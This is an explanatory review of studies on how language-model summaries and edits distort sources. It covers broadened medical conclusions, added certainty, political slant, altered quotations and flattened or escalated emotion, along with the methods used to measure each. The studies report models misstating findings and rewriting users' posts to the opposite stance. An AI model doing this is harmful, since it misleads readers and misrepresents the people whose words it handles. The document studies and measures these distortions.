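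Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity or a reference to particular people, so that a result about study participants becomes a statement about a whole category
- changing the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that worked in a trial becomes one that works
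- turning a description into a recommendation

In one abstract, researchers reported that weekly dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

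Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When asked to summarise them without further instructions, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 summaries with a broad conclusion, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40. An older model, Claude 2, produced 19. The models rarely narrowed a conclusion. Llama broadened 71 and narrowed two, so its changes were systematic rather than random. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies led most of them to produce more broad conclusions. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

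Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with people, using 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that broad conclusions were almost five times as common. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 68% of the AI summaries did. That is still a large difference, but *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison. University press officers, who have more reason to make a study sound important, might have done no better than the models.

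Peters and Chin-Yee count even a change from "did not" to "does not" as broadening, in a sentence about coffee and irregular heartbeats, though many readers would take the two to mean the same thing. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect how widely a finding seems to apply. They showed 432 people and two chatbots scientific findings written as general statements in the present tense, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale, past-tense findings were rated 0.36 points less widely applicable on average than the present-tense statements, and hedged findings 0.30 points less.

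Laypeople also took the general statements to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A scientist checking an AI summary might therefore see nothing wrong with a sentence that misleads lay readers. 6% of people chose the bare general statement as the best way to report a result, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time.

### Certainty in newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from early 2025 and before. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined more recent models and looked at how certain a claim sounds instead of how widely it applies. In one of their examples, a radiologist listed lung disease as one possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

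For each pair of texts, a model judge decided which one expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. It then judged the pair again in reverse order to cancel out any preference for the text that came first. Because each judgment showed which text was more certain, the researchers could count increases and decreases separately. They also checked the judge against 129 people. It matched the average opinion better than a typical individual did, but people often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

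The researchers asked models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as *New York Times* reporting. The direction of the changes depended on the model:

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of claims at fairly similar rates (46% and 56%), but GPT-5.4 mostly weakened claims and Claude more often strengthened them, a difference that a single rate would hide. When the same judge compared the findings with news reports written by people, it found a change in 24%. This is only a rough benchmark, because the human reporters may have had other information and other aims.

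Rewriting one sentence as journalism is a different task from summarising, but Belem and colleagues also gave five smaller or older models 500 complete abstracts, with tasks that included summarising them for a literature review. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims they could match between abstract and output, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They have not yet tested this version of the judge as thoroughly, but all five models increased certainty more often than they decreased it, including GPT-5.4-nano, whose changes to single scientific sentences had been roughly balanced.

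Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for science summaries because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. In the newer tests on complete abstracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 increased certainty in 21% of claims, the second-highest rate of the five. The two studies measure different things, so both results may be right, and a good score on one kind of lost qualification does not guarantee a good score on another.

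These comparisons all use the source as the standard, and for research papers the source is often just the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher. But if the pattern is common, even a summary that matches the abstract word for word can sound more certain than the full paper.

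## Measuring loaded wording and political slant

Tracking facts from source to summary can't distinguish "officials call the supply safe" from "officials insist the supply is safe", because both report the same finding. Researchers measure such differences in wording with word lists, trained classifiers, substitution tests and model judges. They use some of the same tools to measure slant, a lean towards one political side. A text can have either loaded wording or slant without the other. The word "contaminated" is loaded but favours no party, and a summary of a tax plan can favour one party without using loaded words.

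### Word lists

The simplest method is to draw up a list of loaded words, count how many appear per 100 words of the source and of the summary, and subtract. Take the last sentence of the escalated water summary:

> The town has replaced just three of its 40 old pipes, yet officials insist the supply is safe.

If the list contains "just", "yet" and "insist", three of the sentence's 18 words are loaded, or 16.7 per 100. The two findings it draws on contain none, so the summary added 16.7 loaded words per 100.

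Many lists would leave out "just" and "yet", which are common and usually harmless (as in "the tests have just finished"). Without them, the score falls to 5.6. Each listed word adds 5.6 points in a sentence this short, so the score from a single summary is weak evidence, as with counts of facts.

A word count also doesn't distinguish between speakers. If the town's report quotes a parent who calls the delay "a disgrace", a summary that repeats the quotation scores the same as one that uses the phrase as its own description. Researchers can avoid this by checking which loaded words the summary adds, and they should also check which ones it drops. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) treats a journalist's morally charged words as part of what a summary should preserve, so a lower count is not necessarily an improvement.

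### Classifiers trained on annotated news

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so nobody has to list the loaded words in advance. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential competition in which systems had to find propaganda passages in news articles and identify the technique used. Professional annotators had labelled 8,981 passages in 536 articles, each with one of 14 techniques, such as name-calling, exaggeration and appeals to fear. Loaded language was by far the most common technique.

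The organisers included only techniques that an annotator could recognise from the article alone. That excluded "card stacking", a form of selective presentation, because spotting it requires comparing the article with other sources. Researchers who use a classifier for these techniques on summaries therefore need to run it on the source as well.

Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, built a dataset on biased word choice from 3,700 sentences on controversial topics in 14 American news outlets. Trained annotators marked the biased words in each sentence and then decided whether the whole sentence was biased. Their agreement was only about 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement was 0.21 among untrained crowdworkers, who had labelled 1,700 of the same sentences. The crowdworkers called 60% of those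 sentences biased, compared with 44% for the trained annotators. So the labels a classifier learns from depend a good deal on who assigned them.

Researchers usually score classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are biased) and recall (the share of biased sentences that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Spinde and colleagues' best classifier had an average score of 0.80 across biased and unbiased sentences. In the newer comparison in *HierBias* (2026), a system that only assigns weights to the words in each sentence scored 0.62 on BABE, and the best classifier scored 0.85. The second-best classifier scored 0.83 on BABE but 0.74 on a different collection of news articles, and summaries written by a language model may be even less similar to its training data.

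F1 can make a bad classifier look good. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) tested a toxic-language detector on BABE and found 100% recall, 55.9% precision and an F1 of 0.72. A classifier that flagged every sentence would get the same scores if 55.9% of the sentences in the test set were biased.

A better classifier in the same test had a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 80.1%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the unbiased sentences. That error rate matters little when more than half of the sentences are biased. But if only 10% of the sentences in a set of AI summaries were biased, the classifier would correctly flag 80 out of every 1,000 sentences and wrongly flag about 75, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

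### Swapping one word

In a substitution test, researchers change one word in a sentence, show each version to a different random group of people, and ask what it implies. For the water sentence, one group could read that officials "insist" the supply is safe and the other that they "say" so. Everyone then rates, from 1 to 7, how far the writer seems to believe the officials. Suppose the averages are 3.1 for "insist" and 4.0 for "say", with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then

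d = (4.0 − 3.1) / 1.5 = 0.6

These figures are invented, but a result like this would show that "insist" signals doubt. To find out whether readers come to share the doubt, the researchers should also ask how safe people think the water is.

There is some evidence that subtle differences in wording influence whether people see violent acts as patriotism or terrorism (Dunn and colleagues, 2005, cited in *Beyond the Battlefield*, 2025).

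The test works for words like "just" that a list would miss, but it takes a lot of work. "Just", "yet" and "insist" may reinforce one another, and separating their effects takes eight versions of the sentence (2 × 2 × 2). Ten suspect words would take 1,024 versions. The test is most useful for checking a few words that a quicker method has already flagged.

The result also depends on the replacement word. "Insist" would probably seem less loaded if it were replaced with "claim" than with "say", and no verb is guaranteed to be neutral.

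### Model judges

A model judge can consider the whole passage, and researchers can define what it should measure in ordinary language. For example, *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search results about Israel and Palestine, asked ChatGPT-4o to place news articles on a five-point scale from pro-Israel to pro-Palestine. The model also had to explain its choice and list the keywords that most affected it. Such explanations help people find mistakes, though the stated reasons may not be what determined the label.

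Judges of this kind now need little or no special training. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) had three model agents examine a text and debate whether it was biased, ignoring any accusation that cited no evidence from it. The system scored 83.4% on BABE, against 84.1% for the best trained classifier the paper cites.

The result depends on how the prompt defines favouring a side. *Digital Gatekeeping* counts a text as favouring a side if it "elicits sympathy towards it". An accurate report of children killed in an air strike will do that, so a summary that left out the children would count as more neutral, although it is less informative.

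### Checking a judge

Before relying on a judge, researchers should compare its labels with people's labels for the same summaries. If people label 80% of the summaries neutral, a judge that labels every summary neutral will match them 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero. The sample therefore needs plenty of slanted summaries, including mildly slanted ones.

Studies should recruit equal numbers of raters from the political left and right and report the judge's agreement with each group. If the judge matched left-leaning raters 85% of the time and right-leaning raters 65% of the time, the average of 75% would hide the gap. Spinde and colleagues asked their annotators to set their politics aside, which is reasonable but less safe because it is hard to verify.

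The political left and right don't correspond well to the sides in coverage of antisemitism, Islamophobia or the war in Gaza, so raters for these subjects should include Jewish and Muslim readers and people with different views of the conflict. Even written guidelines won't settle every case. The guidelines in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) give a text beginning "President Joe Biden Responds to Hamas Terrorist Attack on Israel" as an example of bias against Palestine, but many readers would consider that a plain description.

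The judge should also be a different model from the one that wrote the summaries. Models tend to favour their own text when rating quality, but with slant the likelier problem is that a model applies the same standard of neutral wording when it writes and when it judges, so it misses its own loaded phrases. A model from another company helps, but companies train on much of the same material, so the human check is still needed.

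### How much of the drift to the centre comes from the judge?

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues' *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) shows how much a measurement of slant can depend on one judge. Nine models each summarised the same 1,000 news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right according to labels from AllSides, an organisation that rates the politics of news. Each model summarised every article under four prompts, which asked for a faithful, centrist, left-wing or right-wing summary. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, then labelled all the summaries, including its own, as left, centre or right.

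This table gives results for six of the models. The last three columns show how often the label matched the requested viewpoint, and the "faithful" column shows how often it matched the original article's AllSides label.

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
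| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

Gemini labelled most of the mismatched summaries as centre. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models drift towards centrist framing, and suggest cautious safety training as a possible cause.

For the faithful summaries, which are the closest to ordinary use, the judge could have produced most of this result by itself. In another part of the study, the models labelled 12,000 original articles, and Gemini's kappa with the AllSides labels was just 0.205. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one-third, so Gemini was right about

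1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3 = 47%

of the time. Kennedy and colleagues report that it used the centre label too often. If it recognised 80% of the centre articles, it must have recognised only about 30% of the left and right ones. A summariser that copied each article word for word would then seem to have removed the lean from most of the partisan ones. The faithful summaries in the table matched the AllSides labels 41% to 44% of the time, only three to six points below Gemini's result for full articles. The two sets of articles were different, so this is a rough comparison, but it leaves little room for a large drift caused by summarising.

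Other work also suggests that Gemini readily labels text as neutral. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) compared how three systems labelled the BBC's pre-war coverage of Israel and Gaza. Gemini called 89% of it neutral, while DeepSeek put about 35% in the centre and BERT, an older type of classifier, put 41% there.

The choice of judge can't explain the differences between models, however. The same judge with the same instructions recognised 95% of Grok 4's left-wing summaries and 12% of Qwen's, so Grok must have followed the request more clearly. The gap between left and right is harder to interpret. The models may write weaker right-wing summaries, or Gemini may need stronger signals before it labels a text as right-wing. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this one judge. Having the same judge label the 1,000 original articles,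 and adding a second judge and human raters, would show how much of the drift is real.

Other evidence on political slant is mixed. The browser audit by Xia and colleagues also found that summaries reduced political bias overall. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, found a liberal drift in older models' summaries of news on polarising issues. *Fair or Framed?* tested seven models on writing articles from collections of opinions and found that they leaned left and were rarely neutral. The models also altered 33% to 38% of quotations so that supporters of a position seemed to oppose it, which is a factual error, not just framing. Both kinds of result can be right, because writing a new article leaves a model more freedom than summarising an existing one.

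### When models edit contested posts

Editing is a stricter test of slant than summarising, because an editor is supposed to keep the writer's opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on improving social media posts and turning arguments into posts, across 13 contested topics. The prompts included instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

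The researchers scored opinions by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checking whether it was closer to the average of the texts in favour of the topic or the average of those against it. They combined five such classifiers into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), which put 87% to 90% of the human-written texts on the correct side. They measured the bias in an edit as the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

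All the models introduced biases, and they tended to push posts in similar directions, including towards feminism and gun control and against atheism and the death penalty. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a wry post about being called ugly for "wanting and trying to make this world a better place" as a proud declaration, which raised its feminism score from 0.70 to 0.97.

The institute's announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026), states that the models "consistently changed the direction" of posts, which mostly means that they nudged posts in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues left posts that switched sides out of the main analysis and counted them separately. Gemma 3 12B switched 61% of the posts against feminism to the other side, but only 0.4% of those in favour. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, switched 19% and 0.9%,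 respectively.

Some of the switches look like misread sarcasm. One person wrote "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a model turned it into a sincere call for climate action. Others may come from a tendency to make posts more positive, since a cheerful rewrite of an attack on feminism easily becomes support for it. The same tendency could explain the result for atheism, where many of the posts "against" were expressions of religious faith. The models' political opinions probably play some part too, because the direction of the edits was moderately correlated with the views the models expressed when asked directly (r = 0.41). But the models expressed positive views on atheism and still edited against it, so a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it will edit.

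Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when such edits spread through a social network. Each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight λ, and the edited views of the people they follow. If the edits keep a fraction m of a poster's opinion and replace the rest with the AI's own position, then in a simple version of the model

long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

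With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the average opinion moves about 1.6 times as far as a single round of edits would move it. In simulations on real networks, it moved up to 8.9 times as far. The people in the model are simulated, and the model assumes that what they read sways them.

The study's test of Grok is closer to summarising. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts Grok to write three points of context. The researchers recreated this feature for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, and GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, judged the points. It found that 35% of the points about pro-choice posts supported the post's view, compared with more than half for pro-life posts. The researchers then removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time and traced the imbalance to one that asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary".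 Without that instruction, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Slant in mild words

Measures of loaded wording can miss slant that comes from mild words. Suppose an article states that police killed a man, and the summary refers to "an incident involving police". Many lists of emotional words include "killing" but not "incident", so the summary scores as less loaded than the article. But the summary's wording favors the police, because readers no longer learn that a man died or who killed him.

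The objection is right about word lists. Neither the flattened water summary nor the plain one has any obviously loaded words, so a list would score them the same. Propaganda classifiers probably have a similar weakness. Da San Martino and colleagues originally had a category for obfuscation and intentional vagueness in their data, but they dropped it because examples were so rare. A classifier trained on the final version therefore has no label for vague wording such as "incident".

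Measures of emotion can miss political slant. In *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), about 54% of pro-Israel messages that mentioned deaths were neutral in sentiment. Slant can also lie in how a text describes people, even without loaded words. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) found that Western news outlets mostly presented Palestinian victims as undifferentiated groups.

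A model judge can do better if its instructions cover such cases. One of the examples that Tsirtsis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 compares the risk of dying from an abortion with the higher risk of dying in childbirth. It contains only figures, but its label is "for" abortion because people use those figures to argue for it. But a judge given such examples may label any inconvenient fact as slant.

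Mild wording is not always a sign of slant. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) discusses a right-wing article that blamed a cancelled event on "stalled negotiations" over a Democratic bill. On a scale from 0 to 1, "stalled" scores 0.25 for arousal, which makes it a mild word. It also scores low on dominance, the sense of being in control, at 0.29, so it may make the Democrats look weak. But if the negotiations had in fact stalled, the word was also accurate.

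Much of the problem with "incident" is that it omits a fact, so the fact checklist can catch it if "a man died" and "police killed him" are separate items. A substitution test can then measure the effect of wording when both facts are present. Researchers could compare "police killed a man" with "a man died when police shot him", which keeps both facts, and ask readers how responsible the police were. If the answers differ, the milder wording has had an effect that a count of loaded words would miss.

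## Measuring emotional escalation and flattening

To find out whether a summary escalates or flattens emotion, researchers score the source and the summary with the same tool and compare the results. They use the same kinds of tool as for loaded wording and slant (word lists, classifiers and model judges), but measuring fear and anger causes some new problems.

### Scoring the emotion in a text

The widely used NRC Emotion Lexicon links English words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative sentiment. Researchers count these words per 100 words of text, as they do with loaded words. Other lists score each word for valence and arousal. In *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, "desperately" and "momentum" have similar arousal scores (0.84 and 0.75 out of 1) but very different valence scores (0.083 and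 0.66).

Word lists ignore context, which matters a lot for reassuring texts because people usually have to name a danger to deny it. Suppose a list of fear words contains "illness" and "contaminated" but no other word in the water summaries. The flattened summary mentions that no one has reported an illness, so it has one fear word in 31 words, or 3.2 per 100. The escalated summary has one in 46 ("contaminated"), or 2.2 per 100. The list would therefore rank the flattened summary as more frightening.

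A sentiment classifier can learn that "no illness" is good news. In their audit of browser summaries, Xia and colleagues used one trained on more than six million Facebook posts by news publishers. It labels a text as negative if the language conveys sadness, anger, fear or disgust, or if it is insulting, sarcastic or strongly critical. Because one label covers all of these, the classifier would miss a change from one unpleasant emotion to another, such as when a summary turns an angry article into a frightening one.

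Classifiers can also react to names. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), a paper on measuring media bias, describes earlier work in which a classifier gave the same phrase a different sentiment label when researchers changed the politician it referred to. Replacing real politicians with fictitious ones reduced the problem. This sensitivity should matter less when comparing a summary with its source, since both usually name the same people, but a summary that drops a name could appear to differ in tone for that reason alone.

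Researchers can measure anger and fear separately by having a model judge rate each one. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each text as expressing no, moderate or strong anger, defining anger as "frustration, irritation, or rage". They used the same scale for fear, defined as "anxiety, apprehension, or dread".

The judge's prompt for anger and fear does not specify whose emotion to count, whereas its prompt for ideology excluded the views of people the author merely quoted. A calm article that quotes a furious senator may therefore count as angry. If it does, a summary that leaves out the quotation would score lower on anger, even if the summariser had not softened the journalist's own prose.

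### Transition tables

Once every source and summary has a label, a researcher can build a transition table with a row for each source label and a column for each summary label. Each cell gives the number of source-summary pairs with that combination of labels. Pairs on the diagonal kept the same label, and a pair's position off the diagonal shows the direction in which its label changed.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reduced such a table to one number. They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Their first score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

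φ = (number of summaries with a changed sentiment label) / (number of summaries)

The average over the four models and two collections was 21.86%. The models (GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini) are now several generations old. Phi-3-mini raised the average by changing the label of 34.5% of the reviews, while the other three changed 14.5% to 16%.

The score counts a summary that adds emotion and a summary that removes it in the same way. Grouping the published transitions for GPT-3.5-turbo by direction gives a clearer picture:

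| Change from source to summary | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive or negative | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| Positive or negative to neutral | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Positive to negative, or the reverse | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Total (φ) | 24.8% | 16.0% |

The model mostly flattened emotion when summarizing reviews. When summarizing interviews, it added emotion almost as often as it removed it, so the higher score does not mean that interview summaries were more emotional than their sources overall.

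Some of the changes are probably mistakes by the judge. Alessa and colleagues checked it on 500 Amazon reviews, and it matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of pairs would get two different labels even if every summary preserved the sentiment (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7%, plus a few pairs with two different errors). Three of the four models had roughly that change rate on reviews. The real share of false changes is likely to be smaller, because a judge that mislabels an ambiguous review may well mislabel its summary in the same way. Some of the 8% may also not be errors, since a star rating can disagree with the review's text. Still, a change rate of 15% from this judge is weak evidence that a model changed the sentiment.

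In one of the paper's examples, a customer loves a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers, then complains about its storage, speakers and battery life, and finally returns it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary includes both the praise and the complaints, but limits the praise to one clause. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. A reader who finished the review might have called both negative.

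The second score measures whether a summary favours the opening of its source. This can affect tone, since a summary of the tablet review that followed its first paragraph would be cheerful. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into three equal parts and calculated how similar in meaning the summary was to each part, on a scale where identical meanings score 1:

ψ = (number of summaries where similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05) / (number of summaries)

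On average, the score flagged 5.94% of summaries for focusing on the opening. The chosen margin of 0.05 is fairly strict. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of reviews had an average similarity of 0.848 to the beginning of the review and 0.826 to the middle, a gap of 0.022, so a lower margin would have flagged many more summaries. The score treats any focus on the opening as a bias, which makes sense for a review but less for a news report, where journalists usually put the most important facts first. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to reduce such changes, with mixed results, but did not test whether the changes affected readers.

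### The browser audit

The most thorough evidence on newer systems comes from Xia and colleagues. They sampled 15,000 political news articles from January 2024 to June 2025, taking 1,000 from each of 15 American outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning). In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Chrome, Edge and Comet and asked the browser's built-in assistant for its default summary, the kind an ordinary user would get. The analysis covers 41,331 summaries of the 13,777 articles that were long enough to use and that all three browsers summarised. The sample has no articles from Breitbart or ZeroHedge, two outlets known for heated writing, because the browsers consistently refused to summarise them.

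On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the judge could not verify from the article. Most problems were loose wording, added background or claims credited to the wrong person, and fewer than 1% of all sentences contained an invented claim. The changes in tone therefore come mainly from how the summaries present real content, though not every pair meets the standard of two accurate texts.

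The researchers checked the labels for slant and emotion against a person's labels for 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The two sets of labels matched 92% of the time for stance towards Democrats, 82% for stance towards Republicans, 80% for ideological bias, 85% for negativity, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. Two people labelling fear agreed on 83% of the texts, so fear is difficult to label partly because of the concept itself.

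The summaries were less biased than the articles for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% got neutral summaries and 5.3% got summaries that leaned left or right. The paper's headline figure for introduced ideological bias is 2.6%, but this appears to be an average of the rates for the two directions.

Edge accounts for much of the difference between left- and right-leaning articles. It reduced the bias of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats, which suggests that it handles the two kinds of article differently.

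All three browsers were more likely to soften praise of Republicans than criticism of them:

| Stance of the article | Number of articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |

Someone who read only the summaries would see slightly kinder coverage of both parties, by about the same amount, even though this pattern looks like a bias against Republicans. The sample contains five times as many articles critical of Republicans as favourable ones, so an average browser softened about 950 critical articles and 344 favourable ones. If a favourable text counts as +1 and a critical one as −1, the average stance towards Republicans rose from −0.24 in the articles to between −0.20 and −0.21 in the summaries. For Democrats,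 it rose from −0.10 to between −0.06 and −0.07.

The asymmetry matters more to people who read mainly pro-Republican articles, since they would lose more of what their outlets intended. Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their summaries and offer an innocent explanation. Critical articles tend to be about the criticism, so a summary has to keep it, while praise often lies in a flattering phrase or one-sided quotation that is easy to drop. This fits the results for Republicans but not for Democrats, where summaries kept praise and criticism about equally. The researchers add that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in pro-Republican articles, so it is easier to lose.

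**Anger and fear.** Anger fell in 56.1% of the angry articles and appeared in only 2.3% of the others. Fear fell in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and appeared in 11.7% of those that did not. The browsers differed a good deal:

| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any anger | 59.5% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Strong anger | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Any fear | 77.6% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
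| Strong fear | 13.7% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 11.0% |

Strong anger almost disappeared in the summaries, but most of the fear remained, perhaps because the facts themselves are often frightening. A summary of a story about missile strikes has to mention the missiles, but it can leave out how furious a commentator was about them. The summaries were also less engaging than the originals for 78% of the articles that a classifier rated as highly engaging.

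### Does a browser add or remove fear?

The fear rates of 21.2% and 11.7% apply to different groups of articles, so comparing them does not settle whether more summaries lose fear or gain it. That depends on how many articles express fear to begin with. If the share is p, then

summaries that lose fear = 0.212 × p

summaries that gain fear = 0.117 × (1 − p)

Equal numbers of summaries gain and lose fear when p, the share of articles that express fear, is 0.117 / (0.117 + 0.212), or about 36%. Below that, more summaries gain fear than lose it. In a collection where 20% of the articles express fear, 9.4% of summaries would gain some and 4.2% would lose some.

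The audit's own sample is far above the break-even share for fear. The paper's appendix lists 10,693 articles with fear and 3,084 without, so 77.6% express it. In this sample of US political news, 16.5% of summaries lose fear and 2.6% gain it, a ratio of about six to one. Science, sport or local news might well fall below the break-even share, but nobody knows whether the browsers would add and remove fear at the same rates there. For anger, the break-even share is only 4%, so summaries of almost any mix of news would lose anger more often than they gained it.

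The counts also reveal that the two rates for fear measure slightly different things. The paper's introduction describes 21.2% of fearful articles as receiving "neutral summaries", but this figure includes articles whose fear fell from strong to moderate. Combining the published rates and totals gives a transition table for an average browser:

| | Summary without fear | Summary with fear |
|---|---|---|
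| **Article without fear** | 2,723 | 361 |
| **Article with fear** | 1,434 | 9,259 |

Only 13.4% of the fearful articles (1,434 of 10,693) lost their fear entirely. Counting only fear that appears or disappears completely raises the break-even share from 36% to about 47%.

The 11.7%, however, leaves out articles whose fear rose from moderate to strong in the summary. The totals imply at least about 200 such articles per browser, unless many summaries jumped from no fear to strong fear. When these articles are included, about four summaries lost fear for every one that gained it.

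The break-even share also differs by browser, at about 18% for Edge, 43% for Chrome and 45% for Comet. Edge added fear to only 6% of the articles without it. For articles on immigration, crime and the Middle East, the summaries added fear at a slightly higher rate than they reduced it (22% and 17% for immigration), but the differences were not statistically significant. Most articles on these topics probably express fear already, so the summaries may still have reduced fear in more articles than they added it to.

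To find out where the added fear came from, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles without fear whose summaries had gained it in all three browsers. Usually the summary had condensed a criticism or threat and dropped the hedges, which made it more direct. For example, an MSNBC article discussed over 20 paragraphs whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks", payments funded by savings from a government cost-cutting drive. The summaries opened by stating that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen.

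In another case, an article began with the news that firefighters had a fire under control and then described how it had started. The summaries began with the fire breaking out and ended with it under control. Both versions contain the same facts, so the judge's label changed because of the order of the facts. This is close to pure framing in the strict sense, and the summariser may have done it just by putting events in chronological order.

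### How much of the change is real?

**Labelling error.** A judge that is right about fear 74% of the time will produce some false changes. Suppose no summary changed the fear in its article, but the judge wrongly switched between "no fear" and "some fear" for a share e of the texts, at random. The share of pairs that seemed to gain fear would be

e × (1 − e)

and the same share would seem to lose it. In the audit, 2.6% of all pairs gained fear (361 out of 13,777), which is what an error rate of just 2.7% would produce. But 10.4% of pairs lost their fear entirely, four times as many. Random errors could therefore explain all of the added fear, but only about a quarter of the lost fear.

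The judge's errors are not really random, and the errors it made on an article and its summary probably often cancelled out. Many of the errors in the 74% figure may also be confusions between moderate and strong fear, which don't affect this calculation. The cases the researchers read also suggest that some of the added fear was real. All three browsers seemed to add fear to the same 70 articles, but this is weak evidence that the added fear was real, because the result would look the same if the judge had missed the fear in an article and found it in all three summaries. It is fairly safe to conclude that browsers reduced fear in this sample, but the 11.7%, and the break-even share of 36% that depends on it, are much less certain.

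The validation sample also has only 100 texts, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, or somewhat more because each article and its three summaries tell the same story.

**Regression to the mean** can make angry articles seem calmer in summary even if the summariser preserves their tone. When the people with the highest scores on an imperfect test take it again, their average score falls because some of the high scores were lucky. Similarly, some articles labelled angry are borderline cases that happened to fall on the angry side, so their summaries tend to score lower. Summaries of articles labelled calm tend to score higher for the same reason. Every figure of the form "x% of angry articles became calmer" includes some of this effect.

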